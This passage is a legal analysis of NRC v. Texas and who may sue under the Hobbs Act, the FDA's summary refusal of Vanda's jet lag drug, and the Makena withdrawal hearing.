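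Kavanaugh thought Texas and Fasken had an ordinary disagreement with the NRC about what a statute authorizes. Nearly any challenge to an agency can be described as a claim that it exceeded its powers, so a generous exception for such claims would make the word "party" almost meaningless. Outsiders can also get to court without the exception, by challenging a refusal to admit them or, if they are admitted, the licence itself. He also found it odd that Fasken accepted the 60-day deadline for its claim but not the "party" requirement in the same sentence of the Act.

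None of the nine justices defended the Fifth Circuit's exception. Haemer (2025), in *Supreme Court Confirms Limits of Federal Court Jurisdiction Regarding Nuclear Waste*, reads this as an apparent consensus that the exception did not apply.

### Gorsuch's dissent

Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, accepted for the sake of argument that only a party before the agency can sue, but disagreed about what counted as the proceeding. Before it could license ISP, the NRC had to complete safety and environmental reviews and hold a hearing if an affected person asked for one. It invited comments on the environmental review, and Texas and Fasken sent detailed ones. The agency answered them in a 684-page final statement, which it incorporated into the licence decision. Gorsuch concluded that both had been parties to an essential part of the licensing proceeding, and that the Hobbs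 Act requires nothing more.

Gorsuch found support in the wording of section 189a, which provides for a hearing "in any proceeding" on a licence. This suggests that the hearing is only one part of the proceeding, and nothing in the section says that joining the hearing is the only way to become a party. Courts also presume that Congress wants judges to be able to review agency actions. Gorsuch argued that if the statute is unclear, a court should not read it as letting an agency decide who can sue it.

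The majority answered that section 189a refers to admitting someone as a party "to such proceeding", meaning the whole licensing case, so a separate review within it does not have its own parties. It also knew of no authority for treating every interested commenter in an adjudication as a party. The majority has the stronger argument. The NRC received about 2,500 distinct comments on the draft ISP review. If a comment were enough, any of those commenters whom the licence would harm could sue, and few people would bother to prepare a contention.

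Gorsuch has a stronger argument about the NRC's refusal to admit Fasken. Under Section 189a, the NRC "shall admit" any person whose interest the case may affect. The licensing board agreed that Fasken was such a person but refused to admit it because Fasken's contentions failed under the agency's own rules. The majority relied on the "shall admit" sentence to hold that only admission makes someone a party, but it did not decide whether that sentence required the NRC to admit Fasken.

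### What the Court left open about storage

The Court did not decide whether the NRC may license private storage sites like ISP's. The agency relies on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which lets it license the possession of three classes of nuclear material that, it says, make up spent fuel. It has had regulations for private storage sites since 1980. Gorsuch relied on the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, which authorizes temporary storage at reactors and at federal sites and states that nothing in it authorizes private storage anywhere else. The majority suggested that this language limits only the 1982 Act and does not affect the NRC's powers under the 1954 Act.

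Kavanaugh and Gorsuch also disagreed about the NRC's record. Kavanaugh cited roughly ten private storage sites that have no working reactor. Gorsuch replied that eight of them were former reactor sites and another was built to reprocess fuel. That left one site comparable to ISP's, which was never built.

The majority said it was not deciding whether the NRC may license private storage of spent fuel away from reactors, but it spent several pages defending the NRC's position that it may. The Regulatory Review's *A Merits Non-Dodge* concludes that the agency would probably keep its six votes if the question came back. Kriha and colleagues think that is a reasonable guess, but warn that some of the six justices may only have wanted to avoid appearing to agree with Gorsuch. A company that builds such a storage site is therefore still taking a legal risk.

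The Fifth Circuit had also vacated a licence for a storage site that the company Holtec planned in Lea County, New Mexico. On 30 June 2025 the Supreme Court threw out that judgment and told the lower court to reconsider in light of *NRC v. Texas*, according to SCOTUSblog's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Fasken Land and Minerals, Ltd*.

The Fifth Circuit dismissed the challenge to ISP's licence on 22 September in *Texas v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). In a two-page opinion, the judges insisted that their earlier decision had "faithfully applied" the court's precedents. The court dismissed the Holtec challenge for the same reason on 20 October in *Fasken Land and Minerals, Limited v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). Both cases were easy because the Supreme Court had already ruled on nearly identical facts.

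### Whether the NRC can choose who sues it

Yeatman, whose organization filed a brief against the NRC's reading of the Hobbs Act, argues that the Court let the agency shield itself from judges. The NRC writes and applies the rules on intervention. In the ISP case it admitted nobody, so nobody could challenge the licence. The majority replied that anyone the NRC turns away can challenge the refusal in court.

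That reply works well against Texas. Haemer points out that a contention can raise an issue of law, so Texas could have raised the argument it later made in the Fifth Circuit. A licensing board might have rejected it, because NRC regulations expressly allow private storage. But Texas could then have challenged the rejection, and a court could have considered whether the NRC had the power it claimed.

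The case of Beyond Nuclear, a campaign group, shows how much can depend on drafting. The group contended that ISP's plan relied on the Department of Energy owning the stored fuel, which the law forbids until a permanent repository opens. Everyone in the case agreed that such ownership would be illegal. But the proposed licence also allowed ISP to store fuel that private companies still owned, which the contention did not address. The group had a better argument, that even offering the illegal option made the application unlawful. But it first raised this at oral argument before the board, and it did not amend its contention when it had the chance.

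The D.C. Circuit reviewed the NRC's refusal to admit Beyond Nuclear and upheld it, then held that the group could not challenge the licence because it had never become a party. But the judges considered the contention as the group had written it and did not reach the better argument.

The reply is weakest when a dispute is about facts. Suppose a board rejects the neighbour's flood contention because her hydrologist's statement isn't detailed enough. An appeals court would consider whether the board applied the contention rules reasonably, not whether the reactor could withstand a flood, and possibly nobody else will have raised that issue. Timing is another difficulty, because the NRC invited petitions on ISP's application in August 2018 but didn't publish its final environmental review until July 2021. Anyone who found a new problem in that review needed good cause to file a late contention.

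An objector who properly raises a legal question at the start can get a judge to review it, so Yeatman goes too far if he means that the NRC can keep such a question away from every court. The agency has much more control over factual disputes, because judges usually defer to it on whether a contention deserves a hearing.

Kriha and colleagues see a benefit in the ruling because it stops opponents from making only a token effort in the NRC's proceedings and then suing to delay a project after the licence is issued. This is a fair reason to make people raise their objections early, but it does not help decide how strict the contention rules should be.

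The D.C. Circuit upheld those rules in 1990, partly because courts at the time accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024. Gorsuch added that the 1990 challengers had attacked the contention rules only in combination with the limits on late filing, and he suggested that someone should consider a new challenge. It would probably fail in the D.C. Circuit, since the Supreme Court also said in 2024 that older decisions of this kind remain binding precedents. A challenger might do better in another circuit or in the Supreme Court, which has never ruled on the question.

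### How to keep a path to court

For reactor cases that the NRC announces from 3 December 2026, an outsider who may want to sue later should work through these steps:

1. Is the deadline in the hearing notice still open? It is 60 days for most new designs, 45 for most licence renewals and 30 for some small increases in power.
   - If so, file a petition to intervene with at least one contention.
     - A state with the reactor inside its borders can skip the proof of standing.
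     - A neighbour gives her address to show standing.
     - A national campaign group names a consenting member who lives near the site.
   - If not, file as soon as possible and show good cause for being late.
2. Does the NRC admit the petitioner?
   - If so, pursue the objection through the agency, then petition a court of appeals within 60 days of the final licensing order.
   - If not, appeal to the Commission. If that fails, ask a court of appeals to review the refusal within 60 days of the Commission's order, without waiting for the licence.
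3. Does the court reverse the refusal?
   - If so, the petitioner can become a party and return to step 2.
   - If not, she can ask the full appeals court or the Supreme Court to take the case. Unless one of them reverses the refusal, she cannot challenge the licence.

A state is the most likely of the three to miss the first deadline, because its position can change with an election. At the Supreme Court hearing, Kavanaugh asked Texas's lawyer to explain the change from Perry's letter to Abbott's opposition. Haemer thinks Kavanaugh was giving Texas a chance to justify its lateness. The lawyer answered that Perry had only ever seen the site as the best of several bad options, which suggested that Texas could have objected from the start.

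A state can also join a hearing on someone else's contention. The Court did not consider whether doing so would make the state a party under the Hobbs Act, so filing its own contention is safer. In the ISP case, there was no hearing for Texas to join.

The NRC may issue a licence while a campaign group is still challenging the refusal to admit it as a party. The 60 days for challenging the licence then begin before anyone knows whether the group will become a party. Beyond Nuclear therefore filed a second petition, against the licence itself. The D.C. Circuit dismissed that petition after upholding the refusal. If the group had won on the refusal, the second petition might have been its only timely challenge to the licence.

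## How a company can contest the FDA's refusal to approve a drug

A drug company can easily become a party because the application is its own, but it has difficulty getting the FDA to issue a refusal that a court will review. The agency usually turns a drug down with a complete response letter, and most companies that receive one never get a final decision to challenge.

### From application to notice

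The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gives the FDA 180 days from filing to act on an application, or longer if the company agrees. The agency has also lengthened the period by regulation. It treats an application as filed only 60 days after receiving it, so that staff can check whether it is complete enough to review. The 180-day clock also stops when the FDA sends a complete response letter, and restarts only if the company resubmits the application, withdraws it or asks for the opportunity for a hearing. The regulation counts a company's receipt of the letter as agreement to this extension.

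In practice, the FDA follows a timetable that it negotiates with the industry under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), which makes companies help pay for reviews. For most drugs with a new active ingredient, it aims to act on 90% of applications within ten months of the 60-day filing date, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *FDA Proposes PDUFA VIII and GDUFA IV Changes*. That is about a year from submission, or twice the 180 days in the statute.

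A company that disagrees with a complete response letter can ask more senior FDA officials to reconsider it through formal dispute resolution. It can also ask for the opportunity for a hearing, and the FDA then has 60 days to approve the drug or issue a notice of opportunity for hearing. After the notice appears in the Federal Register, the company has 30 days to request the hearing itself. The FDA's *Proposal To Refuse To Approve a New Drug Application Supplement for HETLIOZ* (2022), the notice in Vanda's jet lag case, set this deadline.

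The company can appeal a final refusal to a federal court of appeals, whether the FDA issued it after a hearing or by administrative summary judgment. The court will normally consider only objections that the company has already raised with the FDA.

Vanda's attempt to sell tasimelteon for jet lag took far longer than these deadlines suggest:

| Step | Time allowed | Time in Vanda's case |
|---|---|---|
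| FDA approves the drug or offers the opportunity for a hearing | 180 days from filing | Nearly four years |
| Company acts on the complete response letter | One year | Nearly three years, including two internal appeals |
| FDA answers the request for an opportunity for a hearing | 60 days | About two months |
| Hearing starts, if there is one | 120 days from the notice | More than four years |

### Why most refusals never become final

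In *Nostrum Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2022), the D.C. Circuit held that a complete response letter is not final agency action, so a company cannot challenge it in court. The company can still improve its application or request a hearing, and the FDA might then approve the drug. If companies could challenge every letter, courts would often review applications that needed only one more trial or a factory repair.

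Under the ruling, the company itself has to pursue its case to a final refusal. In a complaint against the agency, Vanda Pharmaceuticals (2024) wrote that most companies never get past the complete response letter and argued that the FDA had in effect insulated itself from the courts.

Companies have their own reasons not to contest the letter. If the FDA wants another trial, running it may be quicker than a legal fight, and a good result gives the company a drug to sell. Most companies also expect to bring later products to the FDA and would rather not sue it. So the small number of final refusals doesn't show that companies usually agree with the FDA's reasons.

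Vanda is unusually willing to fight the FDA. Karst (2024), who follows lawsuits and petitions involving the agency, wrote in *Vanda-lay Litigation Industries, Inc* that Vanda's name had come up more than any other company's over the previous several years.

### How summary judgment began

Before 1962, a company had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. That year, Congress began requiring proof of effectiveness too, including for drugs already on sale. The FDA had to review thousands of older drugs and withdraw approval of those that failed the new test. But the law entitled each manufacturer to notice and an "opportunity for hearing" before it lost an approval.

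In May 1970, the FDA issued regulations describing what an adequate and well-controlled study must contain. It also gave itself the power to refuse a hearing when the manufacturer's evidence raised no genuine factual dispute. A manufacturer whose only evidence was doctors' favourable impressions could therefore lose approval for its drug without a hearing.

The Supreme Court upheld this procedure in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973). It held that the FDA could refuse a hearing when the company's own submissions showed conclusively that the company could not succeed. The Court reasoned that Congress could not have wanted pointless hearings, and that holding one for every doubtful drug would have stopped the FDA from removing ineffective drugs from the market.

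To pass the test, a company has to show only that there is a factual dispute that could change the result, not that its drug works. Hynson passed because a majority of the justices thought its evidence was good enough for a hearing.

The D.C. Circuit has since distinguished between precise and general grounds for refusal. If a regulation specifically requires a comparison group and the company's study had none, a hearing would have little to resolve, and the judges defer heavily to the FDA. If the FDA relies only on a general standard, such as the statute's phrase "adequate and well-controlled investigations", it has to show that the company's evidence is "conclusively deficient", not just that the FDA has the better side of a disagreement between experts.

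### What the jet lag trials measured

Vanda applied in October 2018 to sell tasimelteon (Hetlioz) for jet lag. It submitted five clinical trials but relied mainly on three. In those three, researchers recorded people's brain activity to measure either how quickly they settled into persistent sleep or how well they slept during the first two-thirds of the night. All three found a statistically significant improvement in their main sleep measure.

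The researchers also had people rate their alertness on two scales, the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale and the Visual Analog Scale. In one trial, people who took tasimelteon rated themselves significantly more alert the next day than those who took a placebo. Vanda treated this as evidence that the drug also helped people function the next day.

The FDA did not accept that step. Its staff thought that a drug might make travellers feel more alert without making them any better at driving or working. They also objected to the scales themselves, the statistics and the design of the trials. Vanda answered with five expert declarations, and Garcia sets out many of the exchanges in his opinion for the appeals court:

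| FDA's objection | Answer from Vanda's experts |
|---|---|
| The scales measure how people feel, not how well they function | Published studies link scores on the scales to mental performance |
| Some of those studies used Swedish or Chinese volunteers | This makes no difference to whether the scales work |
| The scales are badly designed, and people may not realize that "rather alert" means less alert than "alert" | Many other sleep studies have used the same scales |
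| The sleep measures may not capture the way jet lag disturbs sleep | Jet lag mainly disrupts the first two-thirds of the night, and the FDA has approved other sleep drugs using the time people took to fall asleep |
| Vanda did not specify in advance how it would analyse some of the alertness results | A combined analysis of the three trials found a negligible risk of a false positive |

The last objection was probably the FDA's strongest. If researchers test 20 unrelated outcomes for a drug that does nothing, about one will look statistically significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. A company that chooses its analysis after seeing the data can report that one and ignore the other 19. Researchers guard against this by writing down their planned analysis before the trial produces any results.

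The objection about volunteers was much weaker. Nationality could matter to some questions about a drug, but the FDA had not explained why a sleepiness scale would work for Swedes but not for Americans.

### The ruling on delay

By January 2024, the FDA had still not decided whether to hold a hearing. Vanda had sued over the delay, and on 26 January a federal district court in Washington ordered the agency to either resolve the application or hold a hearing. The application had been pending for almost 2,000 days, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA answers Vanda's yearslong call for public hearing on unsuccessful jet lag* (2026). The judge also found that the FDA's regulations conflicted with the statute's tighter deadlines.

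The FDA responded on 29 February with the summary refusal that Vanda then took to the appeals court.

### The appeals court's decision

Vanda first argued that the Act requires a hearing whenever a company asks for one, citing a provision that a hearing "shall commence" within 120 days of the notice if the applicant accepts the opportunity. Garcia read this as a deadline for any hearing held, not a guarantee of one. The Supreme Court had allowed summary judgment in *Hynson* under very similar wording about withdrawing approval, and he saw no reason to treat new applications differently.

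But on 15 August 2025 the court set aside the FDA's refusal to hold a hearing, because the agency had dismissed expert testimony as assumption. Two of Vanda's sleep experts had cited published research linking the scales to next-day functioning, and when the FDA discussed that research, it mostly raised minor differences between the studies.

The court accepted that the statistical objection could have justified a refusal without a hearing if the FDA had explained it fully and Vanda had failed to answer. But Vanda had answered with the combined analysis, which the FDA's decision did not address directly. A footnote cited a response from the agency's drug centre, which disagreed with Vanda's statistician on a specific scientific question. The court called this a "battle of experts", the kind of dispute that needs a hearing.

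The judges considered only whether the FDA had shown that Vanda's evidence could not succeed. They did not decide whether tasimelteon works for jet lag, and Vanda could still lose on the same evidence after a hearing.

Vanda also lost two arguments because it raised them too late. After receiving the complete response letter, it asked the FDA to approve tasimelteon only for insomnia linked to jet lag. The FDA often considers narrower uses, but not ones a company first proposes at that stage, and the court found this reasonable. The second argument was that the official who signed the refusal lacked the constitutional authority to do so. The court declined to consider it because Vanda had never raised it with the FDA.

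Arnold & Porter's *Lessons From Vanda v. FDA* (2025) warned that the decision could set off an "avalanche" of challenges, because the FDA has routinely denied hearings. This seems unlikely unless companies change how they respond to complete response letters. A company still has to spend years reaching a final refusal, and a successful challenge only gives it another chance to argue its case. The ruling is more likely to make the FDA answer companies' experts in greater detail before it refuses a hearing.

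### The hearing on Hetlioz

In October 2025, the FDA and Vanda agreed to pause the proceedings that followed the ruling while the agency reviewed the application again. The FDA promised to finish by 7 January 2026, according to Fierce Pharma's *Vanda and the FDA make nice, agreeing to squash several disputes* (2025). Vanda Pharmaceuticals said in its *VNDA Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that the new review would include narrower sleep-related uses, which the agency had previously refused to consider.

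In January the FDA again refused to approve the drug. According to Vanda, the agency thought the trials were not "sufficiently analogous to actual jet travel". In its 2024 refusal, the FDA had similarly objected that two of the three main trials took place in a laboratory, without any air travel. The appeals court had already said that this objection also raised a factual dispute.

The FDA commissioner's office granted the hearing on 2 March, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Grants Hearing to Review Expanded Jet Lag Treatment Refusal* (2026). Vanda estimated from public records and historical accounts that the agency had not held a similar hearing for decades, "potentially over 40 years". This estimate is consistent with Arnold & Porter's description of how the FDA normally handles such requests.

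The FDA's *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc.; Grant of Hearing Request Regarding a Proposal To Refuse* (2026), published on 3 June, identified the factual issues for the hearing, scheduled a preliminary conference for 20 July and required participants to disclose data and information by 3 August. In its August financial results, Vanda Pharmaceuticals (2026) said it expected a five-day hearing before an administrative law judge in December 2026. The judge will then issue an initial decision, which the losing side can appeal within the FDA.

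The FDA also let anyone who wanted to participate submit a written notice by 6 July. So the man who thinks his sleeping pill causes memory lapses could have asked to join a hearing like this one without preparing anything like the contention the NRC requires. But he would have had that chance only because the FDA had proposed to refuse the drug and the company had spent years seeking a hearing.

A victory may also be worth less to Vanda now than when it applied. Hetlioz sales fell from $37.1 million in the first half of 2025 to $21.5 million in the first half of 2026. The 2026 figure excludes about $7 million of orders that shipped in June but arrived too late to be counted.

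### The suit against complete response letters

Vanda's other dispute is about the system of complete response letters itself. In May 2023, it applied to sell Hetlioz for people with insomnia who have trouble falling asleep. Vanda told the FDA in its cover letter that it expected an approval or a notice of opportunity for hearing within 180 days. On 4 February 2024, the FDA wrote that the application had deficiencies but did not say what they were. Vanda sued two days later, 278 days after applying.

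The company asked the court to make the FDA act and to strike down both regulations that extend the 180 days. Its argument against the automatic extension is persuasive, because Congress allowed more time when the company and the FDA agree on it, and a company that has just demanded an answer on time has not agreed. The January ruling on jet lag had already found that the regulations conflict with the statute.

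The practical argument for the FDA is that a strict deadline could force it to propose formal refusals of drugs that it would approve a few months later. Many companies would probably rather wait. But the FDA could ask each company to agree to an extension, and a company like Vanda could say no.

Vanda also pointed to the agency's priority review vouchers, which entitle a company to a review within about six months. Companies can sell the vouchers to one another, and recent sales had brought in around $100 million each. Vanda argued that buyers were paying for a speed that the statute already required for every application, and that the vouchers proved the FDA could meet the deadline. They prove this only for some drugs, since reviewing every application that quickly might require many more staff.

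The insomnia application moved faster after the lawsuit. On 11 April 2024, after receiving its complete response letter, Vanda asked the FDA for an approval or a notice, and the FDA issued the notice on 6 June (Federal Register, 2025). Vanda requested a hearing in July and sent its supporting evidence in August. The FDA refused the drug without a hearing and published the refusal in the Federal Register in March 2025, about 22 months after the application. The jet lag application had taken more than five years to reach the same point. A determined company can therefore get a final refusal much faster than Vanda did in its first case, though still not within the statutory timetable.

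Vanda has also kept challenging the authority of the FDA officials who decide its applications. In July 2026, a district court dismissed one such suit for lack of jurisdiction because Vanda had already challenged the refusal in the D.C. Circuit, according to AHLA's *D.C. Circuit Petition over FDA’s NDA Denial Stripes Lower Court of Jurisdiction* (2026).

### Whether the FDA should refuse drugs without a hearing

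The main argument for summary refusal is that hearings take up the time of scarce experts. A scientist who spends weeks preparing to testify about jet lag has less time to review the next drug. Fierce Biotech's *Vanda sues FDA over hearing delay as agency points to mass layoffs* (2025) reports that the FDA blamed staff layoffs and Vanda's many lawsuits for its delay in handling another hearing request, about a stomach drug. If every company with a failed trial could demand a five-day hearing, patients might wait longer for drugs that work.

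This concern was more urgent in *Hynson* than it is for new applications. The drugs in the 1970s review were already on sale, so a manufacturer could profit from a long hearing even if it expected to lose. A company whose new drug the FDA has refused earns nothing from the proposed use while it waits, so it has less reason to request a hopeless hearing, although some companies might still do so to pressure the agency.

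The argument for hearings is that without them the FDA judges its own reasoning. Its drug centre proposes the refusal, and the commissioner's office decides whether the company has raised a genuine dispute. These offices are separate, but in Vanda's case the commissioner's office also treated detailed expert testimony as an assumption. Vanda exposed the mistake only because it could pay for five expert declarations and years of litigation.

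The apparent 40-year gap between hearings is weaker evidence against the hearing process than it seems, because companies with promising drugs can often win approval by running another trial. The cases that reach a final refusal may therefore be mostly weak ones. Still, it would be surprising if none of them had involved a reasonable disagreement between experts.

The FDA could reduce the need for hearings by writing more precise requirements. For example, it could require companies to specify in advance how they will analyse every result they intend to rely on. A company that broke this rule would have little to dispute, and the courts would be more willing to uphold a refusal without a hearing. Precise rules would be harder to write for questions like whether a sleepiness scale measures next-day functioning, and hearings are most useful for those disputes.

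In its budget request for 2027, the FDA asked Congress to remove the 180-day deadline, write complete response letters into the statute, and replace hearings on refused drugs with an appeal modelled on its faster procedure for withdrawing accelerated approvals. Karst (2026) called this the "Anti-Vanda Proposal" in *FDA’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget is Chock-Full of Legislative Proposals*. It did not appear in any of the four earlier budgets that Faegre Drinker's *FDA-Related Legislative and Regulatory Proposals and Funding Change the President's FY27 Budget* (2026) compared. Congress has to renew the user-fee programme by 30 September 2027 and could include the change in that bill.

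Vanda objects that the change would formalize the FDA's delays, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Vanda Urges FDA to Withdraw FY 2027 Proposal Extending Drug Review Timelines*. But a faster appeal could help companies that cannot afford eight years of argument. The official deciding it would have to be independent of the original reviewers and answer the company's experts point by point. The company would also need a clear right to go to court afterwards, since it took a court to establish that the FDA had not properly answered Vanda's evidence.

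## How the FDA withdraws an approval: the Makena hearing

A company facing the withdrawal of an approval can usually keep selling its drug until the dispute ends, so it has more to gain from a long dispute than a company whose new drug the FDA has refused. The FDA can usually keep a new drug off the market with a complete response letter, but to withdraw an approval against a company's wishes, it normally has to propose the withdrawal, offer a hearing and issue a final order. This can take many years. In August 2026 the FDA granted Kremers Urban a hearing on its generic methylphenidate tablets, nearly ten years after proposing to withdraw their approval in October 2016, according to RAPS (2026), a professional society for people who work in drug regulation.

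### How accelerated approval was meant to help

Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug for a serious illness before it is known whether the drug benefits patients. The FDA accepts an effect on something easier to measure, such as tumour size, if that effect is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. In return, the company normally has to run a confirmatory trial, and if the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval through a shorter procedure. The agency created this system by regulation in 1992 and Congress put it into the statute in 1997, according to the FDA's *Proposal To Withdraw Approval for the Breast Cancer Indication for Bevacizumab; Hearing* (2011).

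Under the original procedure, the company had 15 days to request a hearing after the FDA proposed a withdrawal, and another 30 to submit its evidence. The hearing was public and informal, without rules of evidence. An advisory committee attended and gave its advice, and the Commissioner then decided whether to withdraw the approval.

The FDA could withdraw the approval if the confirmatory trial failed to verify the drug's benefit, or if the evidence as a whole did not show that the drug was safe and effective. It did not have to prove that the drug was useless. But withdrawal in these cases was optional (the law's word was "may"), so a company that had lost the scientific argument could still argue for keeping its drug on sale.

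### Makena's two trials

Makena is a weekly injection of a synthetic version of progesterone, a hormone that helps sustain pregnancy. On 3 February 2011 the FDA gave it accelerated approval for women who were pregnant with one baby and had had a spontaneous preterm birth before.

The approval rested mainly on one trial, Trial 002. Witten (2023) explains in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* that women on the drug were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks than women on a placebo. The trial did not show fewer deaths or serious illnesses among the babies, and was not designed to. The FDA assumed that preventing early births would probably make babies healthier, and required a larger trial to check this.

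That trial, PROLONG, enrolled 1,708 women, nearly four times as many as the first. It found no significant effect on a combined measure of newborn death and illness, so it did not confirm that Makena benefited babies. It also found no significant effect on births before 35 weeks, failing to reproduce the drop in early births that had led the FDA to approve the drug.

The researchers had trouble recruiting women in the United States, and most participants were in Ukraine and Russia, according to BioSpace's *FDA Adcomm Votes 14-1 to Pull Covis’ Makena from the Market*. The company later based its main argument on this. The approval itself may have made recruitment harder, since an American woman who could get Makena from her doctor had little reason to risk getting a placebo.

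### Four years on sale after the failed trial

The dates in the FDA's *Final Decision on Withdrawal of MAKENA (Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate)* (2023) show which steps took up the time after the agency proposed the withdrawal. The PROLONG trial had failed in early 2019.

| Stage | Ended | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Approval to PROLONG's failure | Early 2019 | About 8 years |
| Failure to the drug centre's proposal | 5 October 2020 | At least 18 months |
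| Proposal to the grant of a hearing | 18 August 2021 | 10.5 months |
| Grant to the start of the hearing | 17 October 2022 | 14 months |
| Hearing to the presiding officer's report | 19 January 2023 | 3 months |
| Report to the final decision | 6 April 2023 | 2.5 months |

The dispute lasted 30 months from proposal to decision, and the hearing took three days. Pink Sheet's *Makena Enforcement Discretion, Compounding Still In Limbo Post Long-Awaited Withdrawal* notes that Makena stayed on sale for more than four years after the failed trial. That was about a third of its time on the market. Many doctors stopped prescribing the treatment before the FDA acted. The company reported that use had fallen by 45% since the trial's publication, but a large number of women were still taking it.

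The company caused little of the delay. An expert panel voted nine to seven for withdrawal in 2019, but the FDA's drug centre took nearly a year to propose it (Mezher, 2020, *FDA seeks withdrawal of Makena, generics from market*). AMAG, which then owned Makena, requested a hearing nine days after the proposal and had submitted its evidence by 4 December 2020. The FDA took another eight and a half months to grant the hearing. Over the following year, the presiding officer settled disputes over documents, wrote the questions for the hearing panel and chose some of its members.

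### Three days in October 2022

Celia Witten, the deputy director of the FDA's biologics centre, presided over the hearing by video. The FDA's drug centre argued for withdrawal, and Covis, which had bought AMAG after the hearing request, argued against it. Witten had asked both sides what expertise the panel needed. Its 15 voting members included ten practising obstetricians, a biostatistician, an epidemiologist and a patient representative.

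Each side presented its case and then took questions from the other side, the panel and Witten. Under the FDA's *Proposal To Withdraw Approval of MAKENA; Hearing* (2022), each side could have up to three questioners. Companies selling generic versions could submit written questions, since they would lose their approvals too, but nobody else could question either side. Doctors and patients could apply to speak during the four hours set aside for the public.

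Covis argued that PROLONG had tested the wrong women. Its participants had a lower risk of preterm birth than those in Trial 002, and the two groups differed in race, marital status, education and drug or alcohol use. Early births were also less common in PROLONG's placebo group, which Covis said left too few for the trial to detect an effect.

The drug centre replied that the rate in the placebo group was within the range for American women with a previous preterm birth. It also reasoned that if Makena worked only in high-risk women, it should have worked better in the riskier groups within each trial, but the centre found no sign of that. In Trial 002, the drug's effect was no different in Black women than in others.

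This answer is good but not conclusive, because a trial as small as Trial 002 could easily miss a difference between groups of women. But Covis relied on even less. Its best evidence came from 87 women in PROLONG, about 5% of the total, whom it picked out after the trial ended. Covis also used a new measure of success, which the drug centre pointed out would count a stillbirth the same as a live birth.

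Panel member Susan Ellenberg gave the clearest reply to the claim that PROLONG had too few early births. She said the point would interest her if the results had favoured Makena without reaching statistical significance, but they had not favoured it at all.

Twenty members of the public spoke, including patients who credited Makena with helping them. Milena Berhane of the Preterm Birth Prevention Alliance argued that evidence from women of colour in the United States should count for more than a failed trial among mostly white women in Europe. Adam Urato, a doctor, asked why anyone assumed that synthetic hormones were safe for a fetus, and recalled DES, a hormone that doctors gave pregnant women for more than 30 years with tragic results. Elise Erickson, a midwife and researcher, warned against assuming that the drug worked in Black women because of their race. She thought researchers could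 study it in high-risk communities, but only with the women's consent.

The panel then voted on three questions:

| Question | Yes | No | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did PROLONG verify a benefit to babies? | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Does the evidence show that Makena reduces preterm births? | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| Should Makena stay on sale during a new trial? | 1 | 14 | 0 |

Covis complained afterwards that Witten had narrowed the last question, which kept members from voting on the company's offer to restrict Makena to higher-risk women, according to Pink Sheet's *Makena Panel Vote Adversely Influenced By Framing Of Withdrawal Question, Covis Says*. A vote on that offer would have been easy to add and would have removed the grievance, but it probably wouldn't have changed the outcome. One member said during the discussion that he could imagine approving the drug for a very high-risk group, but that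 nobody had produced the evidence.

In January Witten recommended withdrawal. Covis then asked to phase Makena out gradually so that women could finish their 21-week courses (Axios' *FDA pulls Makena approval, leaves patients without preterm birth treatment*, 2023). Covis also offered to withdraw the drug voluntarily at some later point. The drug centre preferred a formal order, which would set a definite date and remove the generic versions at the same time (Pink Sheet's *Makena*). On 6 April 2023, Commissioner Robert Califf and Chief Scientist Namandjé Bumpus ended all the approvals immediately.

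### Prosecutor and judge in one agency

The FDA's drug centre approved Makena, proposed its withdrawal and argued the case, and the head of the same agency decided it. To make this fairer, the FDA kept the officials arguing the case apart from those deciding it, an arrangement called "separation of functions". It had done the same as a matter of policy in an earlier case about the cancer drug Avastin, and said then that no statute or regulation required it to.

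Acting Commissioner Janet Woodcock stepped aside because she had been involved in the drug centre's earlier work on Makena. Denise Hinton, then the chief scientist, took her place and granted the hearing. Witten came from a different centre and could only recommend a result. Both sides could respond to her report in writing before Califf and Bumpus decided.

Covis therefore had a decision-maker who had not brought the case against it but was not independent. The drug centre and Witten both ultimately answer to the Commissioner, and Witten returned to her ordinary job at the agency afterwards. By contrast, the NRC's licensing judges have judging cases as their main job, and the law protects their independence in that role.

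The FDA also lifted the separation shortly before the final decision so that the Commissioner's office and the drug centre could plan what to do next, according to Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval*. If Califf and Bumpus had already decided, this probably did no harm, but the FDA could have avoided any doubt by waiting until it had announced the decision.

### Whether Makena should have stayed on sale

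Covis's most sympathetic argument was that women at risk of another preterm birth had no other approved treatment. Preterm birth is more common among Black women, so withdrawal would harm them most if Makena worked. Covis also warned that pharmacies might mix their own versions of the drug under looser manufacturing standards.

This argument depends on the drug working. Ellenberg said, "Nobody needs a drug that doesn't work." She and several others accepted that PROLONG had not proved Makena useless. In her view, researchers knew no more about whether it worked than they had before anyone studied it.

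Covis and the drug centre mainly disagreed about whether Makena should stay on the market while it was unclear if it worked. Covis wanted to keep selling it while running another trial. The centre expected that trial to take ten years or more, by which time Makena would have been in use for over 20 years without anyone knowing whether it helped. Makena's known risks include blood clots and allergic reactions. One study had also found more cancer among people exposed to the drug in the womb, though the centre considered that evidence inconclusive.

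Covis said a new trial would be easier with Makena on the market, but most of the panel thought it would be harder. The patient representative said that if the drug was on sale, she would find a way to get it rather than join a trial. Witten agreed with the majority, though she didn't think this should decide the case.

The FDA was right to withdraw Makena. Accelerated approval allows patients to take a drug on weak evidence because better evidence is coming. If a company could keep its approval after a failed trial by promising another one, it could sell the drug on weak evidence indefinitely, and companies would have little reason to finish their trials quickly. Covis could still study Makena without the approval, as companies study nearly every new drug before it is approved.

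### Avastin's faster hearing

The FDA had held one comparable hearing before, over the use of Avastin for breast cancer. The agency gave that use accelerated approval in February 2008. Two later trials had disappointing results, and in December 2010 the FDA's drug centre proposed to withdraw the approval. The proposal covered only breast cancer, so Avastin would stay on sale for other cancers. That is presumably why Fortune (2023) called Makena the first drug of this kind that the FDA had formally forced off the market.

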